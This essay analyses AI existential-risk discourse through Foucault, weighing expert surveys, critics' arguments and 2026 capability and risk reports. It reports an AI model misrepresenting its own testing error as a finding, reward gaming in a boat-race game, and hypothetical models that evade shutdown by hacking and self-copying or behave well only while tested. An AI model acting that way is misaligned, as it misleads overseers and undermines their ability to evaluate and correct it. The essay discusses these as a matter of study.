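Estimates based on very different kinds of knowledge look alike when they are expressed as numbers. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one in a million chance that an asteroid or comet will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and a one in ten chance that AI will. Craters and telescope surveys support the first figure, while the second is Ord's own judgement, as he makes clear. But both appear in the same table, so a reader can divide one by the other and conclude that AI is a hundred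 thousand times as dangerous.

People in the field often prefer a speaker's own judgement to a borrowed one. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 specialists to answer from their own model of the world rather than defer to others. This stops one famous person's guess from being counted as 17 separate opinions. It also makes each answer harder to check, because a listener can't look up an intuition as they could a citation.

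Signing a statement commits a speaker to much less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) quotes a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of people signed, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement keeps Bostrom's grouping but drops his clause about humanity's potential. It gives no probability, date or remedy, so someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% and someone who thinks it is 90% could both sign.

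Pollsters then used the sentence as a survey question. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, and in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. In Foucault's terms, signing the sentence and answering a survey question about it are different ways of making a statement, even when the words are the same. Hinton signed it publicly and may have to defend it, whereas a voter's answer was counted as part of a percentage.

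In a risk report, a company speaks about its own products. Anthropic claimed in its report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. This claim is narrower than a p(doom), and outsiders can examine its grounds. METR did so in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), drawing partly on examples the public version left out. Readers of the review have to trust METR about those examples, as a court had to trust a doctor about an examination it had not seen.

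### What a survey can establish

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI. He emailed 1,090, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine learning conference, and about a tenth replied. They said how well they knew various technical terms and rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average ratings differed sharply between groups:

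| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field finds two clusters of belief, one in which AI is a controllable tool and another in which it is an uncontrollable agent. The division between them is not sharp, though. Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate these risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

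He also found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and that people who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated. He suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and causation may run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The survey also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported it. Familiarity can't settle who is right, since people who know the vocabulary of homeopathy are probably also more likely to believe in it, though that doesn't make the two subjects alike.

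Field had each person read one of four texts, including an ordinary news article as a control, and found no significant change of opinion. Kestin and Soares got a different result at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Kestin questioned him. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and 6 lowered it, and the median rose from about 50% to about 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend, and one of the researchers was the speaker. Even so, an hour's talk could change these estimates, so they are a poor measure of anything except opinion.

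Fisher and Severini argue on historical and conceptual grounds that disputes about AI's future depend on beliefs about history, such as whether technical progress stays exponential. They show that confident extrapolation has failed in both directions. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks growth always levels off, expected internet use to settle at about 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

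Fisher and Severini apply the same scrutiny to *Superintelligence*. Bostrom rejected the arguments of earlier prophets of the singularity and relied on surveys of experts. But only 31% of those contacted for the more recent survey replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. Many may have got their expectations from the prophets whose arguments Bostrom had rejected. Researchers could then repeat beliefs from the movement's books and have their answers counted as independent evidence. Fisher and Severini think this likely but don't show what the respondents had read.

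They are less convincing when they suggest that the main questions may never have full answers, because events can test some of the beliefs involved. Their sceptics include the economist Daron Acemoglu, who doubted that machines learning from people would outperform them. As Kestin and Soares note, AI systems have since contributed new results in theoretical physics, and they reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had expected.

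No such test exists for extinction. The largest survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. It asked 1,321 of them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%, with a mean of 16.2%. It asked a different group for the probability that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. Respondents were evidently not basing their answers on a settled estimate.

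The survey shows that serious worry about AI extends beyond a fringe, and that experts disagree. As evidence about the future, an average of opinions is only as good as the judgement behind it. Weather forecasters have good judgement partly because they find out every day whether they were right, but nobody can get that practice with extinction. If humanity survives the century, that won't show that a 5% estimate was wrong, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to check. A government may still reasonably act on such an estimate when it has nothing better, as it might listen to engineers who are uneasy about an untested bridge.

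### Which threshold the field has crossed

People now discuss existential risk in regular ways that differ from those of theology and science fiction, so this discourse has probably crossed Foucault's threshold of positivity. It is harder to say whether it has crossed the threshold of epistemologization, at which people present some statements as setting the standards for the others.

The evaluators count in favour, as do researchers who write rules for their colleagues. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles, such as having an independent team try to break any major safety claim. It also provides a scoring scheme, and raters who applied it to eight papers gave similar scores.

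The case against begins with Navaie's own pilot study of ten alignment papers, in which he found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is tiny, and he coded it alone. Researchers also disagree about what AI safety is. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the simple view that it covers all research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but find that this conflicts with how many people in the field talk. One of the experts in *Studying People to Study AI* says that AI safety has not matured enough to accept studies of people as a necessary part of evaluation.

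The missing checks are a weaker objection than they seem, because Foucault requires only that a discourse claim standards, not that it meet them. They are better evidence that alignment research has not reached the next threshold, scientificity. A stronger objection is that the standards don't govern the rest of the discourse. Navaie's principles apply to research papers, and most public statements about extinction are made elsewhere.

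The answer therefore varies across the subject. Astronomers who track asteroids were working in an established science long before Bostrom classed their results under existential risk. Alignment research has probably crossed the threshold of epistemologization, since a reviewer can now say what a paper should have tested and didn't. Estimates of extinction from AI have not crossed that threshold. Yampolskiy and LeCun each think the other is badly wrong, but neither can name a required step that the other left out.

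## What the analysis leaves open about the things themselves

Doubts about whether AI poses a serious risk can be reasonable, but the history of the discourse doesn't justify them on its own. An archaeology of AI risk is still likely to make readers more sceptical, because they learn how much the talk of superintelligence owes to a short passage from 1965, a few online forums and a cryptocurrency fortune.

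### From "formed" to "false"

Spelled out, the sceptical reader's reasoning goes something like this:

1. A discourse formed the object "superintelligence".
2. If a discourse formed an object, nothing in the world corresponds to it.
3. So nothing in the world corresponds to "superintelligence".
4. A warning about something that doesn't exist is false.
5. So the warnings about superintelligence are false.

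An archaeologist can support the first premise, but the second is false. General paralysis was an object of psychiatric discourse, and a bacterium turned out to cause it. People's practices make money real, so in that case the first premise even supports the opposite conclusion.

The second premise sounds plausible because "object" can mean either a topic within a discourse, as it does for Foucault, or a thing, as it does in ordinary speech. People can produce a topic by talking and setting up institutions, but that alone doesn't determine whether a bacillus or a machine matches it. Foucault's notion of the referential determines only what would count as a match. A critic could weaken the premise to say that discourses *sometimes* form objects to which nothing corresponds. This is true, but the third line no longer follows.

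The fourth premise fails too. Most people who warn about superintelligence agree that nobody has built one yet, and their warnings are about what would happen if somebody did. An engineer can be right that a planned dam would burst even if the builders listen to her and never build it.

### When talk is poor evidence

A better argument is about whether widespread concern among well-informed people is a reason for concern, as people usually assume. With so much money and so many careers involved, people might have talked about superintelligence just as much if it were impossible. If so, the amount of talk is not evidence either way about whether it is possible.

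Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let H be the hypothesis that somebody will build a superintelligence within twenty years, and T the fact that people talk about it as much as they do:

odds of H given T = prior odds of H × P(T if H is true) / P(T if H is false)

A reader who starts with a probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. If this much talk is three times as likely when H is true as when it is false, her odds rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If it is equally likely either way, the last fraction is 1 and she stays at 10%.

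Her estimate does not drop below 10%, however, because the repaired argument only removes a reason for belief. To bring it below 10%, a critic would have to show that people would talk less about superintelligence if it were coming than if it were not, which would be hard.

The critic also needs evidence that the talk ignores the facts, and this is easier to find for some statements than for others. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan's 2025 essay in Noema magazine, points out that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since at least the middle of the twentieth century. A forecast that people repeat whatever happens carries little information. Test scores carry more, because a laboratory that reports its results honestly would report a lower score if its model did worse. A computer-checked proof depends even less on anybody's hopes. The repaired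 argument therefore works well against opinion polls and signatures but badly against test scores and proofs.

It also applies to sceptics. Someone who has dismissed every new machine in the same words for thirty years tells us no more about the latest one than someone who has welcomed them all. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, writes that excitement about AGI is "white hot, and that makes me suspicious". His suspicion is sensible if it leads him to check the claims, but excitement alone is weak evidence, since people get excited about real discoveries as well as about things they want to sell.

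### Critics who argue in both ways

O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, writes mostly about where talk of existential risk came from and whom it serves. He traces it from Cold War strategists at the RAND Corporation through Good and Yudkowsky to Bostrom, whose book, he says, "laundered existential risk into respectable discourse". In his view, warnings of catastrophe let companies pose as humanity's reluctant guardians, who need a lot of capital and very little regulation.

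He makes few direct arguments against superintelligence. Besides the slipping forecasts, he mentions the lack of a scientific consensus and says the early theorists had little contact with real AI systems. Near the end he sets the question aside because his proposals, such as giving workers a say over the software that manages them, don't depend on whether AGI arrives. That is true of the proposals, but he also writes of "imaginary future minds" and "non-existent AGI" as reasons to spend less time on alignment, and that argument requires him to show that such minds won't appear.

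El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, draws on Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two critics of the technology industry, to call the existential-risk thesis an ideological distraction from surveillance and the concentration of computing power. That claim is about what the thesis does, and a discourse can serve an interest and still be right, as Foucault said of political economy. El Louadi therefore needs the several direct arguments he also makes against the thesis.

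His main one is that nobody has observed the intelligence explosion Good described. Up to November 2025, he says, attempts at self-improvement levelled off after one or two cycles, and people devised every major advance in how AI systems work. He also says that performance improved smoothly as developers used more computing power, and that progress was becoming more expensive. Annual spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

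The MMLU figures are weak evidence, because scores cannot exceed 100% and gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. The absence of an explosion deserves more weight. El Louadi says that sixty years without one should lower our estimate of its probability, which is generally sound reasoning. How far the estimate should fall depends on when an explosion would have been visible. Good's loop starts only once machines can design better machines, so believers and sceptics would both have expected no explosion by 1985. Only the last few years of the record can help decide between their views. El Louadi concedes that data up to 2025 do not rule out a later acceleration.

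Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, makes the most varied case. In the subtitle of his article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". An earlier version had appeared by May 2024, when the Internet Governance Project, which he directs, listed among its targets the idea of general machine intelligence and the habit of treating machines as if they were people (IGP 2024).

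According to Georgia Tech's summary, Mueller starts from the lack of an agreed definition of AGI and says that society shapes how far AI can go. He also thinks computer scientists are often poor judges of a technology's social and political implications. This affects how much weight their opinions deserve, but they could still be right about the machines. The disagreement over definitions makes the claim that "AGI is coming" unclear, but it doesn't show that a system meeting one of those definitions is impossible to build.

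Mueller's direct arguments are more useful. In one of his examples, an AI playing a boat-racing video game scored more points by going round in circles than it could by winning. He attributes this to a fault in the reward rather than to the machine having a will of its own, and says programmers can correct such faults. Bostrom's followers would accept this explanation, since they argue that a machine may pursue exactly what it was told to. They disagree with him about whether people would notice the fault in time and still be able to fix it. Mueller also argues that a data centre can't maintain itself, so an AI would need robots, a power supply and infrastructure to escape human control, and people could refuse to provide them. This objection doesn't depend on how the talk about AGI arose.

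### Three popular objections

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out three objections from the press as numbered premises and found all three inadequate. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. This affiliation is a reason to check the reasoning, just as a critic's interests would be.

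The *distraction argument* says that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues doubt its causal claims. ChatGPT's success, for instance, could explain both the rise in investment and the rise in worry. They also point out that executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played down the dangers of their products. They cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covers bias, fraud and lost jobs, as evidence that politicians still attend to present harms. O'Sullivan cites the same order for the opposite conclusion, because it placed its strongest obligations on very large models and future systems. Both descriptions are accurate, so the order is evidence that each kind of harm received some attention, but not that one drew attention away from the other.

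Even if the distraction argument is completely right that concern about existential risk draws attention away from present harms, that does not make the risk any smaller. A town council that spends all its time on a possible flood may neglect its schools, but the flood may still come.

According to the *argument from human frailty*, AI is dangerous only because people are careless, ignorant or malicious, so we should work on those failings and put little effort into studying scenarios in which machines take over. Swoboda and colleagues reply that several research groups could each act sensibly and still together produce something dangerous. A defender can call their lack of coordination a frailty too. But if every mistake counts as a frailty, the advice to reduce frailty is no guide to what to do, and working that out may require studying the scenarios the argument sets aside.

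Mueller's point about robots and power belongs with the *checkpoints argument*, the argument that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous machine. They can decline to build it, keep it away from weapons or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues think the later chances are worth little, since a superintelligence could get resources by hacking, persuade people to help and copy itself. Much of this reply comes from the definition of superintelligence. If a superintelligence greatly exceeds people at nearly everything, it greatly exceeds them at avoiding shutdown. But the definition can't establish how much any degree of intelligence achieves against a locked door or a shortage of chips.

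They are also pessimistic about stopping beforehand, because no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. However, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that after a wave of incidents with misaligned models, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety. Companies can evidently slow down after something has gone wrong, but a voluntary slowdown by two of them falls far short of the cooperation that the argument requires.

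None of the three objections depends on how the discourse arose, and Swoboda and colleagues do not examine the inference that something does not exist because a discourse formed it. Assessing that inference requires considering AGI, superintelligence and existential risk separately, because different kinds of fact would settle each case.

### Whether AGI exists

In 2006 astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, but Pluto itself did not change. Whether AGI exists also depends partly on a definition. People can change the answer by switching to another definition already in use, without changing any machine. Once they have chosen a definition, the answer depends on what the machines can do.

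The evidence from late 2026 is uneven. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematical problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that the model set a record in mathematics on the research group Epoch AI's index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 slightly in software engineering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that in November the business professor Ethan Mollick called the newer Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". The same model had solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

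Epoch AI also gave models its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The researchers had already dropped simple chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt.

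Newer models did not change the overall conclusion. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two ranked highest on Epoch's index.

These results are evidence that AGI has not arrived by the economic standard in OpenAI's charter, but they are far from decisive, since Epoch's employees do only a small part of the world's work. The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence that it has arrived if intelligence is efficient learning, as Chollet holds. An archaeologist can explain why Brockman and Marcus use different standards, but has to look at the test results to find out which standards the models meet.

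### Whether anyone could build a superintelligence

A superintelligence would be an artefact, like a fusion power station, so evidence about what machines can do bears on whether one can be built. Some of the best evidence came from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that the refutation came with a computer-checkable proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. In November both companies released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), ranked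 it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far.

These proofs make it very hard to maintain that AI can only rearrange what people have already worked out. They don't establish superintelligence, because they all come from one field. Mathematics may also be unusually favourable to AI, because a program can check a formal proof, so an AI can make a huge number of attempts and identify the ones that succeed. No program can check whether a research plan is worth a year's work. Epoch's models did worst at open-ended tasks of that sort and had trouble turning promising ideas into workable experiments.

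This weakness matters for Good's argument because improving AI systems takes experiments as well as theorems. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, regarded GPT-6 Astra as the automated research intern he had wanted. A system at an intern's level could speed up a laboratory's work without being able to run the laboratory.

METR looked for this acceleration at Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. El Louadi's statement that nobody had observed self-improvement therefore needs updating. A company whose AI speeds up the development of the next AI has part of Good's loop, though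 people still direct the work and the gains may shrink as the problems get harder.

The published evidence doesn't show how much AI R&D at Anthropic has accelerated. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Even those who saw the evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

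Mueller is right that physics limits how much any machine can compute, but to rule out superintelligence he would have to show that the limit lies close to human ability. The birth canal limits the size of the human brain and food limits its energy supply, but neither limits a data centre.

### A probability nobody can observe

Existential risk is harder to assess, because a claim about it is a claim about probability. No past observation can settle the probability of something that has never happened. People can still break it into steps and look for evidence about each:

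P(catastrophe) = P(AI becomes capable of it) × P(it acts against us, if capable) × P(safeguards fail, if it does)

With invented values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the result is 1%. If the first value rises to 0.8 and the others stay the same, the result is 8%. In practice the others might rise as well, since a more capable system would probably also be better at defeating safeguards. (The formula covers only one route to catastrophe and leaves out people who use AI as a weapon.)

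Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly breaks up a narrower question. It claims, among other things, that known faults in the behaviour of Anthropic's models are unlikely to do much harm, and that severe undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company's overall conclusion as a best guess, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

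Their reason matters more than their verdict, since the safety of present models is poor evidence about stronger ones if it comes mostly from weakness. In that case, the mathematical proofs of the following weeks are relevant to risk as well as to capability. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that abilities and tendencies will change suddenly as models grow.

Another limitation on the list is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A dangerous model that knew it was being tested could behave well until the test was over. Good behaviour would then be about as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, so it would be very weak evidence of safety. The repaired argument applies the same reasoning to alarming talk. Cotra similarly argues that companies' alignment scores may show only that training taught the models to do well on those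 benchmarks. She describes the science of losing control of AI as "nascent", with no settled methods of measurement.

Researchers could get better evidence by building tests that a model can't tell apart from ordinary work, finding out whether incidents become rarer as models grow stronger, and recording forecasts about the next year that events can prove wrong. Such evidence could change the estimate a lot, but it couldn't confirm it the way a telescope confirms an orbit. An account of how Oxford philosophers, forum writers and company employees came to speak about extinction doesn't change the values in the formula, but readers can use it to see which estimates are independent of one another and so should be counted separately.

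### When the thing is real

Archaeology is still useful when the thing a discourse describes is real. The syphilis bacterium explains why Bayle's patients became paralysed, but not why they were in an asylum or why a court might have asked a psychiatrist about them. If everyone agreed that some machine was superintelligent, a historian would still have to explain why American legislators included danger in their definition of superintelligence and why private companies held most of the evidence about the machine. O'Sullivan's question of who gets to decide what people build would also become more urgent.

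The archaeology also helps people judge the evidence. Hong and colleagues observe that benchmarks often use tasks that are easy to grade, so the abilities we know most about are partly the ones that were convenient to test. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could publish its conclusion about the company's research but not most of the grounds for it. Foucault's questions about who may speak, from which institution and with what access to the thing discussed can help a reader decide how much to trust that conclusion. The discourse can even change the machines, when developers train them on text about AI.

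The three objects therefore call for different evidence:

| Object | What archaeology can show | What it cannot show | What evidence would bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | How rival definitions arose, what each leaves out, and who gains when one prevails | Whether a given machine meets a given definition | A stated definition, then tests against it, including real work that employers would accept |
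| Superintelligence | How a few concepts came to support one another, and which assumptions people seldom state | Whether such a machine is possible, or how soon anyone could build it | Results beyond the best humans in many fields, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research and whether the gains last |
| Existential risk | Who can speak about it with authority, and which estimates share a source | How probable a catastrophe is | Tests that a dangerous model would fail, trends in incidents, the record of safeguards, and short-term forecasts that events can prove wrong |
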